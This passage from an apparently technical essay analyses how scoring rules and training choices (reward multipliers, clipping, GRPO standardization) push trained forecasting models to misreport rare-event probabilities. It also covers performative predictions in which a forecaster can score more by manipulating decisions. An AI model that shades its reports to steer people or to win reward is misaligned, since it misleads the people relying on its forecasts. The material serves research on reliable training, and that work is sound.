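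How much concentrating the weight helps is less clear. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites a classical statistical result suggesting that the ordinary logarithmic score is best for testing which of two forecasts is better, even when extreme events are the main concern. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighted rules can help if a forecast is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere. Buja and colleagues similarly expect tailored rules to help most with simple models that cannot fit the probabilities well everywhere. Large language models are very flexible, which suggests they would benefit less, although a short training run may leave errors that have to be traded off in the same way.

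### Putting the stakes into the reward

A more direct way to make catastrophes count is to multiply the reward. Whether the truthful report stays optimal depends on what the developer multiplies.

A proper rule stays proper when the whole reward for a question is multiplied by a positive number fixed in advance. Parulekar and Liu rely on this when they give rarer events more weight in their averages. The multiplier could be the population of the valley below each dam. Under the quadratic rule, a multiplier of about 123 would make reporting 0.1% instead of 1% for the dam reduce the expected reward by as much as reporting 50% instead of 60% on an ordinary question. Like a change of rule, the multiplier would not reduce the number of dam-years the developer needs to detect the error.

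Multiplying the reward only when the disaster happens is tempting, since missing a disaster is the expensive mistake, but it makes the rule improper. Call the multiplier v. The expected reward becomes

p·v·S₁(q) + (1 − p)·S₀(q),

where S₁ and S₀ are the rewards when the event does and does not happen. Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected reward for an event with probability pv/(pv + 1 − p). Under any strictly proper rule the best report is therefore that probability, whose odds are

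v · p/(1 − p).

With v = 100, a model maximizes its reward by reporting a 1% risk as about 50% and a 0.1% risk as about 9%. An observer might mistake these reports for excessive caution.

Anyone who knows the multiplier v can undo the distortion by dividing the reported odds by v, but it is better to do the conversion inside the reward. If the model reports q and a program changes it to vq/(vq + 1 − q) before applying the multiplied rule, the best report is p again. With the quadratic rule and v = 100, this gives a strictly proper rule with weight proportional to 1/(1 + 99q)³, about 75% of which lies on thresholds below 1%. The multiplier then emphasizes decisions about small risks without inflating the reports.

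The most extreme multiplier comes from judging forecasters only after disasters. Quiet years then don't affect the score, so the best report is always 100%. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and illustrate it by simulating forecasts of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. One forecast used all the available information, and another was always 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the informed forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the biased forecast 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast scored better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12.

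People do judge forecasters more harshly for missing a catastrophe than for raising a false alarm. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors accused the seismologists of failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

### When disasters are missing from the data

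The odds formula also describes training data that contain too few disasters. Suppose a data set includes every dam-year without a failure but only one failure in ten, perhaps because the other records are lost or disputed. This has the same effect on the average reward as setting v = 0.1, so the best report for a 1% risk is about 0.1%. The model would look well calibrated on any test set that omits the same share of failures.

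Turtel and colleagues exclude questions whose outcomes they cannot determine unambiguously. This is harmless if the chance of exclusion does not depend on what happened. If records of disasters are unclear more often than records of quiet years, the exclusion lowers v and teaches the model to understate the probability of disasters.

Adding disasters to the data has the opposite effect. Developers often balance a data set when one outcome is rare. If they collected equal numbers of failures and quiet years for dams that fail at a rate of 0.05% a year, v would be about 2,000, and a model would score best by reporting a 1% risk as 95%.

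A developer who knows the sampling rates can correct for them. If the data include only one of every ten failures that occur, multiplying the reward after each included failure by ten brings v back to 1. This is a legitimate use of an outcome-dependent multiplier, but the estimate then rests on very few failures. No multiplier works if the data can never include the event. A catastrophe that destroyed the developer, or everyone, would leave nobody to compute the reward. In that case v = 0, and the best report is zero under all three rules, however likely the catastrophe is.

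### Warnings that change the outcome

So far we have assumed that the model's report doesn't affect whether the dam fails. But people ask about a dam's risk so that they can act if it is high. Suppose a badly leaking dam has a 10% risk of failing if nobody intervenes. The operator lowers the reservoir whenever the model reports a risk of 5% or more, and lowering it cuts the risk to 1%.

| Report | Operator's response | Resulting risk | Expected quadratic reward |
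|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10% | −0.0981 |
| 4.9% | none | 10% | −0.0926 |
| 5% | lowers reservoir | 1% | −0.0115 |
| 10% | lowers reservoir | 1% | −0.0180 |

No report is correct here. If the model reports 10%, the risk to the dam falls to 1%, and if it reports 1%, the risk stays at 10%. The model earns the highest expected reward by reporting 5%, which matches neither risk. This is the lowest report that triggers the precaution, so it is the closest the model can get to 1% while keeping the risk at 1%. The logarithmic and spherical rules also make 5% the best report.

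In this example the reward at least favors the precaution, because a 1% risk is easier to predict than a 10% risk. But a developer could reverse that by adding a point to the reward whenever the event happens. The rule would still be proper for ordinary forecasts, where the report cannot affect the event. Here, though, a report of 5% would earn −0.0015 and a report of 4.9% would earn 0.0074, so the model would do better by keeping its report just low enough that nobody takes the precaution.

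*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies, in general, forecasts that influence the events they predict. It counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the forecaster's own probability for the event once the forecast is out. The paper shows that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where some other report scores higher. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except when that report is 0 or 1.

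The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the fixed point is 10%, and each percentage point added to the report moves the true probability by a tenth of a point. The probability rises if the forecast is self-fulfilling, such as a prediction of a bank run, and falls if the forecast is a warning that people heed. The best reports are as follows.

| Rule | Best report, self-fulfilling | Resulting probability | Best report, self-defeating | Resulting probability |
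|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 8.0% | 9.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Quadratic | 5.0% | 9.5% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| Spherical | 0% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 9.5% |

Under the spherical rule, this slight influence is enough to make zero the best report for a bank run with a 9% chance of happening. The reason is that a change in the report now has two effects on the expected reward. Moving it away from the resulting probability loses reward in proportion to w(q), while making the outcome more predictable gains some. At the best report the two effects balance, and the gap between report and resulting probability is

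a · (S₀(q) − S₁(q))/w(q),

where a is the strength of the influence, here 0.1 or −0.1. (The spherical rule's zero is an exception, because the balance point would be below the end of the scale.) The logarithmic rule's large weight near zero keeps the gap small for rare events, and that is a real advantage over the other two rules.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small, given a limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules must penalize errors of the same size exponentially more at some points on the probability scale than at others, so a model trained with such a rule might be careless where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

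All of this describes a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. Training on questions that have already resolved, as Turtel and colleagues did, does not reward influence, because the model's reports cannot change those outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the behavior might still arise. A model could learn to search for the report with the highest expected score, or developers could keep the models that score best in deployment. A model trained only on historical data might also generalize badly once it can affect what it predicts.

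Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining on new outcomes, while treating those outcomes as fixed, leads to honest fixed points under suitable conditions. The leaking dam example does not meet those conditions. If the model reported 10%, the operator would lower the reservoir and the failure rate would be 1%. The model would then learn to report 1%, the operator would stop lowering the reservoir, and the failures would return.

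### Remedies

The simplest repair is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recommend in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. For the dam, the model would report a 10% chance of failure if the reservoir stays full and 1% if the operator lowers it. Both numbers can be correct whatever the operator decides, provided the report affects the dam only through that decision and nothing else influences both the decision and whether the dam fails. The operator also needs both numbers, because a precaution that leaves some risk is worth taking only if it reduces the risk enough.

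Forecasters can still gain by misleading when they give conditional forecasts, because only the forecast for the chosen action is scored. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, in which a project succeeds 50% of the time under one plan and 25% under another. A manager picks the plan with the higher reported chance. An honest forecaster expects a quadratic reward of −0.25. A forecaster who claims that the better plan has a 20% chance steers the manager to the worse one and expects −0.19, and nobody finds out that the 20% was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem in general.

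The proposed solutions all require something extra:

- **Random choice of action.** Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that honesty becomes optimal if the decision maker gives every action some chance and divides the reward by that chance. For the leaking dam, the operator would sometimes have to leave the reservoir full on purpose. Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions.
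- **Payment by results.** The reward can be the value of what happens to the decision maker. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small enough accuracy reward also makes the forecast for the chosen action honest. Someone has to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general, though dam agencies already estimate the lives at risk.
- **Removing the reward for predictability.** Boeken and colleagues also suggest estimating how far the forecast is from the true frequency and penalizing only that distance. Their estimate for the quadratic rule needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, and one dam supplies only one a year.
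- **Competition.** Hudson scores two or more models against each other, so that each gets its own score minus the average of the others'. Steering the decision maker toward a predictable outcome then helps the rivals equally. In toy experiments this kind of training prevented manipulation and could remove it from models that had already learned it. The main proofs assume that all the models know the true probabilities.

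In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that model.

Another proposal is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. For the dam, that probability is 10%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the person asking is about to read the answer, so the number describes a situation that won't occur. The objection is right if the goal is to predict what will happen, but an operator deciding whether to intervene needs to know the risk of doing nothing.

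Heitzig proposes that the model report a set of probabilities instead of one. It should be the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on all or part of it. The empty part also counts, and represents giving no answer. In the leaking dam example, the risk is 10% if the model gives no answer, so the set must contain 10%. Acting on 10% lowers the risk to 1%, so the set must also contain 1%. Acting on 1% brings the risk back to 10%, and the set is complete. The model would have to report both 1% and 10% and could not choose between them. Heitzig acknowledges that sets are difficult to elicit with proper scoring rules, which makes it harder to train a model to give such answers.

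## What people do when they are paid by these rules

The case for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters work out which report has the highest expected reward and then give it. Economists have tested this assumption on people, using events whose probabilities the experimenters control.

### Guessing the urn

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told undergraduates in Pittsburgh the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one. The students then reported the chance that the draw had selected the red urn. They already had the right answer, so any other number was a false report.

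The pay followed the quadratic rule, except that the score determined the chance of winning $8 instead of an amount of money. Someone who reported a probability q that the urn was red won with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule. It is meant to keep risk aversion from distorting reports, because anyone who wants the best chance of winning $8 should report truthfully.

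One group of 60 students saw the chances of winning for each possible report, and another group of 60 did not. The experimenters told both groups that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

| | Saw the chances of winning | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all questions | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the answer was 50% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| False reports when it was not 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
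| Of these, reports shifted toward 50% (share of all reports) | 28.3% | 5.8% |

Information about the incentives made people less truthful, and most of the extra false reports were too close to 50%. Another group learned its chances of winning only from feedback after each round, and its false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias toward 50%, but false reports remained common. The ordinary quadratic rule did no better than the binarized one. In an online version with the quadratic rule, information about the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review of such experiments, concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

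The lowest probability in the urn experiment was 20%, and its results give conflicting hints about rarer events. Among students who saw the chances, reports moved on average 29% of the way to 50% when the answer was 20% or 80%, but only 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. If reports also moved 29% of the way for a 1% risk, the average report would be about 15%. But the students also made guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and when those balls proved which urn it was, 84.5% of reports were exactly 0% or 100%. The pull toward 50% may therefore weaken again somewhere between 20% and zero.

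### The flat maximum

The students lost very little by misreporting because of the flat-maximum problem. Under any smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected reward is zero at the truthful report, so small departures from the truth barely reduce the expected reward. In the urn experiment, a report wrong by ten percentage points lowered the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

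The same misreport can seem to protect people if they are wrong while losing them little if they are right. Danz and colleagues consider a person who is 99% sure that the urn is red but reports 89%. If the urn is blue, the chance of winning rises from 2% to 21%. If it is red, the chance falls only from 99.99% to 98.79%. An engineer who thinks a dam has a 1% chance of failing and reports 11% makes the same trade.

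A tenfold understatement, reporting 0.1% instead of 1%, costs even less. With an $8 prize and the quadratic rule, the expected loss is 0.065 cents, and the prize would have to exceed $12,000 before the loss reached a dollar. The rules can be compared by scaling them so that a certain and correct report earns $2 more than a report of 50%, as it does on average under the quadratic rule with the $8 prize. The expected loss is then 0.028 cents under the spherical rule and 4.1 cents under the logarithmic rule. Even 4.1 cents would not persuade many people to reread an inspection report.

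### How much risk aversion matters

Economists long blamed risk aversion for overcautious reports. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, calculates how large the effect should be. He assumes exponential utility, a standard model in which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The person's best report q then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp((S₀(q) − S₁(q))/R),

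where S₁ and S₀ are the rewards if the event does and does not happen, and R is the person's risk tolerance, which is larger for people who mind gambles less. For a rare event S₀ is larger than S₁, so the best report is above p.

Bickel scales the rules so that a report of 50% earns 0 and a certain, correct report earns 1. If the risk tolerance R is also 1, equal to the stakes, the best report differs from the honest one by at most about 20 percentage points. If R is 10, the difference is under 4 points. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, the logarithmic reward could be multiplied by up to $1,400 before the difference exceeded 3 points. An $8 prize is far too small for this effect to matter, and Danz and colleagues found that students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

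Risk aversion distorts reports least under the logarithmic rule over most of the scale, which is one of Bickel's two reasons for preferring that rule. He notes that this advantage disappears near 0 and 1. For reports below about 10%, the logarithmic rule has the largest gap between the two possible rewards, so a risk-averse person has more reason to hedge. His formula gives these best reports for a dam.

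| Warranted probability | Stakes relative to risk tolerance | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | one tenth | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | one tenth | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| 1% | equal | 14.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| 0.1% | equal | 3.9% | 5.6% | 2.7% |

Bickel concludes that risk aversion has a small overall effect, which is true in percentage points. But a rise from 0.1% to 5.6% would change a decision about a dam.

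### Comparing the rules on real forecasts

One laboratory study suggests that the logarithmic rule makes people more cautious. Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, paid 48 Princeton students to forecast moves from an earlier experiment, in which pairs of players had repeatedly chosen between green and red. A third of the students were paid under the logarithmic rule, a third under the quadratic rule, and the rest under an improper rule that paid in proportion to the probability they had given to the actual move. Their forecasts were on average 10.2 percentage points away from 50% under the logarithmic rule, 16.4 under the quadratic rule and 19.4 under the improper one.

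The caution was sensible, because the players chose each color about half the time. When students paid by the quadratic rule gave green a 10% chance, players chose it 36% of the time. Yet Palfrey and Wang found no overall difference in accuracy or calibration between the two proper rules. They doubt that risk aversion explains the gap in caution, because it should distort reports about equally under both rules, and they leave the cause open. The payments may have contributed, because if the true chance was 50%, a report of 10% lost an expected 23 cents under the logarithmic rule and 16 cents under the quadratic rule. The experimenters did not allow reports below 10% or above 90%, so the study cannot show how people report rare events.

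Bickel also prefers the logarithmic rule because it ranks forecasters more sensibly when a question has three or more possible answers. Its reward depends only on the probability given to the right answer, while rewards under the quadratic and spherical rules also depend on how the forecaster divided the rest. Over five years, 1,030 students at Stanford took exams in which they gave probabilities to four answers per question. The three rules ranked total exam scores almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.991. On individual questions, however, the quadratic and spherical rules could give a student a lower score than a classmate who had put less probability on the right answer. On one question, such reversals would have involved about 30% of the class.

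This objection does not apply to questions with only two outcomes, such as whether a dam will fail. The probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other, so all three rules rank any two forecasts of a single event the same way. Their rankings can still differ over a series of events, because the rules penalize large mistakes by different amounts relative to small ones.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules can rank the same forecasters very differently. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. The person who came third under the quadratic rule came last under the logarithmic rule, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. That person's average logarithmic penalty was 1.08. Someone who said 50% every time would have had a penalty of 0.69, and seven of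 the ten did worse than 0.69. Ten people are too few to show how often such reversals happen, but a developer who picked the best forecaster from this group would have picked a different person under each rule.

### Contests that reward only the winner

Many forecasters compete for a prize that goes only to the top scorers. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modeled forecasters who care about their rank as well as their score. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their actual beliefs.

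*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and whose only rival reports 90%. If the forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event does not happen. If they report anything above 90%, they win whenever it does, which raises their chance of winning, by their own estimate, from 20% to 80%.

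For rare events, the same incentive can lead people to report a probability of zero. If an engineer believes a dam has a 1% chance of failing and a rival reports 0.5%, a truthful report wins only if the dam fails, while a report of zero has a 99% chance of winning by the engineer's own estimate. Changing the scoring rule would not help, because the same report wins under all three rules on a single yes-or-no question.

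People exploit these incentives. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data science platform Kaggle, said he modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make truthful reporting strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which forecasters with better scores have better chances of winning.

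Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, contrary to a common belief, having many questions does not ensure honest reports when one forecaster is far ahead. Suppose each of many coins lands on a particular side 90% of the time, and one forecaster knows which side, while the rivals report 50% for every coin. Under the quadratic rule, a truthful report of 90% wins if more than 70% of the coins land as expected, while a report of 70% wins if more than 60% do, so the leader should hedge. Weaker forecasters have the opposite incentive, which is to exaggerate and hope to get lucky. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will report approximately truthfully if both think they could win and neither is sure what the other will report.

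### What carries over to a trained model

Flat incentives are the part of this that applies most directly to language models, because they come from the reward rather than from human psychology. If the expected reward barely changes between reports of 0.1% and 1%, as under the quadratic and spherical rules, training does little to correct the model's reports, and an existing tendency, such as reporting round numbers, may persist. But flatness alone doesn't determine the direction of the error, so people's bias toward 50% doesn't imply that models will have the same bias.

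Language models face the same incentives as forecasters in a contest if developers make rewards depend on rank, for example by reinforcing only the best-scoring of several responses, or by training many models and keeping the one at the top of a leaderboard. Where disasters are rare, both methods will usually favor the lowest reported probabilities. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so it is not a contest of this kind. Witkowski and colleagues' lottery similarly subtracts the other forecasters' average score, which does not change which report is best. That reasoning does not cover GRPO's next step, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

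Training aims to raise the average reward, so there is no reason to assume that a model is risk-averse about its reward. A developer could produce the effect of risk aversion by passing the reward through a function that flattens out at high values, and Bickel's analysis would then apply with that function in place of human utility. A model also does not have to understand the scoring rule, because training updates its weights whether or not the prompt mentions the rule. Explaining the rule in the prompt might still change what the model reports, but the experiments on students cannot show whether it would.

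## How the training algorithm changes what the reward asks for

When a developer chooses the logarithmic rule, the training program usually sets a minimum score and restricts the answer's format, and it may rescale the rewards before using them. These steps can change which reported probability earns the highest reward, especially for probabilities near zero.

### Putting a floor under the logarithm

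A training program cannot work with the logarithmic rule's infinite penalties. Turtel and colleagues therefore clip every reported probability to between 0.1% and 99.9% before they compute the reward. The worst valid forecast then scores ln 0.001, or about −6.9, which is better than the −8 they give for an answer with no usable probability.

With this floor, reports of 0.1%, 0.01% and zero all earn the same reward. If the evidence warrants a 0.05% chance that a dam will fail, reporting zero earns as much as reporting the truth, so the clipped rule is proper but no longer strictly proper. For the leaking dam, where the evidence warrants 1%, reporting zero lowers the expected reward by only 0.0141 compared with the truthful report, the same as reporting 0.1%.

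The floor could be much lower, since moving it from 0.1% to one in a million only doubles the worst penalty, from −6.9 to −13.8. Tan and colleagues suggest a higher floor of 1/203, about 0.5%, to keep models from earning more reward by giving deliberately wrong answers. They trace the idea to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" from 1966. That floor may do little harm on math problems, but it would remove any reason to distinguish timber dams from concrete ones, because both types fail at yearly rates below the floor.

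A small change in the code, putting a floor under the probability given to the actual outcome instead of clipping the report itself, has a worse effect. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALPHABET*, where they trained a model to search a news archive and forecast events, in their runs with the logarithmic reward. With their floor of 0.001, the reward for a small report q is ln(max(q, 0.001)) if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not.

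They prove that this version is not proper. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.05% risk that a dam will fail. If the dam fails, the truthful report and a report of zero both earn −6.9. If it holds, the truthful report earns −0.0005 and a report of zero earns 0. Reporting zero therefore never earns less than reporting the true risk, and it earns slightly more whenever the dam holds, which is nearly always.

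Their proof covers risks below the floor, but reporting zero also beats the truth for some risks above it. A report of zero has an expected reward of p ln 0.001, which is higher than the truthful report's for every risk p up to about 0.27%. At a warranted 0.2%, for example, the expected reward is −0.0138 for zero and −0.0144 for the truth. The prompt in the same study instructs the model never to assign 0 to an outcome unless it is truly impossible, so the reward favors an answer that the prompt forbids. Clipping the report before computing the reward for either outcome, as Turtel and colleagues do, removes the advantage of zero. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem in their main runs by using the quadratic rule, which needs no floor.

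### What the answer format allows

Many prompts ask for a whole-number percentage. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best report is then one of the two allowed values on either side of the warranted probability. For an average dam, with a risk of 0.05%, the best report is either 0% or 1%.

Whether a report of 0% or 1% earns the higher expected reward depends on the scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, 0% is better for any risk below 0.5%, and the spherical rule has almost the same threshold. Under the unclipped logarithmic rule, 1% is better for any risk above zero and below 1%, because a report of 0% could earn minus infinity. If reports are clipped at 0.1%, 0% is better for risks below about 0.39%. A model that gives every sound dam a 1% chance of failing may therefore seem to be hedging when it is only choosing the higher-scoring of two inaccurate reports.

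Some systems allow an even narrower range of forecasts. Ye and colleagues compared their model with an adapted version of BLF, a forecasting system that makes a model keep a running record of its beliefs. They followed BLF's convention of clipping yes-or-no forecasts to between 5% and 95%, so the adapted version's lowest possible forecast is 100 times the average dam's yearly failure rate.

A model may not learn to report small probabilities even if the answer format permits them. Turtel and colleagues accept any decimal between 0 and 1 and give 0.75 as the example in their prompt. That allows 0.0005, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen reports that the model produces. If the model always writes two decimal places, no sampled response will contain 0.0005, so the reward can't directly make that report more common.

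A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when every response in the group states the same probability, because every reward then equals the group's average, whether or not the event happens. Changing the scoring rule does not help, since every rule gives equal rewards to equal reports. Suppose a model answers 1% to questions about unlikely disasters in 90% of its responses. About 43% of groups of eight will then be unanimous. If it does so in 99% of its responses, about 92% will be. Setting a floor on the probabilities used for scoring makes identical rewards more common. With a floor of 0.1% or higher, for example, reports of zero, 0.01% and 0.1% all earn the same reward.

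### Dividing by the standard deviation

In the standard form of GRPO, the number that determines how strongly an update reinforces response i is its advantage:

advantage = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where rᵢ is the response's reward and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Without ε, the advantage is undefined for a unanimous group, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out for right-or-wrong rewards.) Turtel and colleagues and Tan and colleagues subtract the mean but leave out the division, which is called reward standardization.

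Standardization puts the rewards for all questions on a similar scale. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, standardization makes the model maximize 2 arcsin √s instead of its success rate s. This gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest questions but doesn't change the goal of training, because both quantities are highest when every answer is right.

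Forecasts are different because every response in a group is scored against the same outcome, and the standard deviation of the rewards depends on that outcome. The four responses from the first section put the probability of a dam failure at 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 10%. The table shows their advantages under the quadratic rule, with and without dividing by the standard deviation. The averages assume that the evidence warrants a probability of 1%.

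| Report | Not divided, dam holds | Not divided, dam fails | Not divided, average | Divided, dam holds | Divided, dam fails | Divided, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00255 | −0.0560 | 0.00196 | 0.593 | −0.731 | 0.579 |
| 1% | 0.00245 | −0.0380 | 0.00205 | 0.570 | −0.497 | 0.559 |
| 10% | −0.00745 | 0.132 | −0.00605 | −1.732 | 1.724 | −1.697 |

Without the division, a failure pushes the 10% response much more strongly than a quiet year does, so one failure can offset many quiet years. With the division, the two pushes are equally strong, even though quiet years are 99 times as common. The division shifts the highest average advantage from the truthful 1% response to the 0.1% response.

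*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found a related problem with rewards from a learned model of human preferences. The division did harm when rewards were noisy and tightly clustered, but had little effect when they were sparse and free of noise. Forecasts of rare events resemble the harmful case, because rewards differ very little in years without the event and a single outcome is very noisy evidence about a probability.

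### The target that standardization creates

Ye and colleagues derive what the standardized update favors when the group is large. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the model's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it does not. The update then points where an ordinary proper rule would point if the warranted probability had different odds, namely

p/(1 − p) × (σ₀ + ε)/(σ₁ + ε).

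They call this the tilted target. It has the same form as the distortion caused by multiplying the rewards for one outcome, except that here the multiplier depends on the model's reports.

When the sampled reports lie close together, the weight function gives the multiplier directly. Suppose the reports are spread narrowly around q, with standard deviation s. The reward's slope in q is (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and −q·w(q) if it does not, so

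σ₁ ≈ (1 − q)·w(q)·s and σ₀ ≈ q·w(q)·s.

Both the weight w(q) and the spread s cancel from the ratio. If ε is negligible, the target odds under every smooth proper rule are

p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

A model that truthfully reports 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so its target odds are 1 to 9,801, or about 0.01%. Once its reports reach 0.01%, the target is about one in a million. For any warranted probability below 50%, the target is always below the current report, so training keeps pushing the report down, to zero or the lowest value available. For warranted probabilities above 50%, training pushes the report up toward certainty.

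Once the model's reports are consistent, standardization turns any smooth proper rule into an improper one. Dividing the slopes by their standard deviations leaves 1/s if the event happens and −1/s if it does not. These are the slopes of the absolute-error reward, scaled by 1/s. That reward is improper and favors a report of zero for rare events.

With only two responses per question, the result holds even when the reports are far apart. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. All three scoring rules give more reward to the lower report when the dam holds and to the higher one when it fails, so they give identical training signals. If the warranted risk is 1%, the lower report gets the higher reward 99% of the time.

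The distortion is weaker when a model's reports vary more widely, but it doesn't disappear. If a model states 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally often when the evidence warrants 1%, the formula gives a target of 0.056% under the quadratic rule, 0.058% under the spherical and 0.025% under the logarithmic. The logarithmic rule normally protects best against understatement, but here it gives the lowest target.

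Standardization doesn't always make forecasts more extreme. If the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₀ and σ₁ are equal and the target is the true probability. Ye and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation makes a forecast more extreme whenever the more likely outcomes have the smaller reward spread. This condition holds for a rare event once most reports are near zero.

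They also show that, without ε, multiplying all the rewards for one outcome by a constant leaves the standardized advantages unchanged. If a developer multiplied the reward for every dam failure by 100, or by a number based on the population below each dam, standardization would cancel the multiplier.

The constant ε limits the drift when ε is large compared with the reward spreads. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001 in their standardized runs. If the warranted risk is 1% and the spread of the model's reports stays at a tenth of their average, this ε would stop the drift under the quadratic rule at a report of about 0.02%, because the reward differences between reports near zero become so small. The logarithmic rule keeps its rewards further apart, so the drift would continue to about one in ten million. A larger ε would stop the drift sooner, and one much larger than both reward spreads would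 restore the truthful target.

### Collapse in a small experiment

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the effect on artificial data with known probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions and randomly assigned each to one of 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers that produced one of 99 tokens, representing probabilities from 1% to 99%. The reward was logarithmic.

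With standardized GRPO, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it, so categories with true rates of 5% and 45% would receive the same report. The expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when the researchers removed only the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. An error of 0.239 is about what we would expect if every report collapsed to 1% or 99%, since the categories below 50% would have an average true rate of about 25%, which is 24 points above the reported 1%.

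Two other training algorithms also produced well-calibrated reports. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline, had an error of 0.005. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, had an error of 0.002. Accuracy, counting any report above 50% as a "yes", was 0.75 in all four cases, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

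The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on the results of real biological experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in human cells. It answered with a number from 1 to 99, and the researchers tested it on genes not in its training data. The calibration error was 0.292 with standardization and 0.036 without it.

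That comparison probably overstates the damage in a carefully monitored run. The standardized model's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, and a developer could have stopped there. Bereket and Leskovec kept going to see where the predictions would settle. Strong effects are naturally rare, but they balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes". The experiment therefore did not test the model on rare events.

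All of this training used the logarithmic reward. In an appendix, Bereket and Leskovec calculate the advantages for the quadratic rule and find the same bias toward extreme reports. They suspect that the bias affects strictly proper rules generally because the rewards are strictly concave, but they do not prove this. Concavity cannot be the whole reason, since the spherical reward is not concave in the report. The derivation from the weight function also applies to closely spaced reports under the spherical rule.

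GRPO usually includes another kind of clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. It appears harmless here. Bereket and Leskovec got nearly the same results with and without it, and Gao and colleagues prove that it does not change the points where training can settle.

### A test on real forecasts

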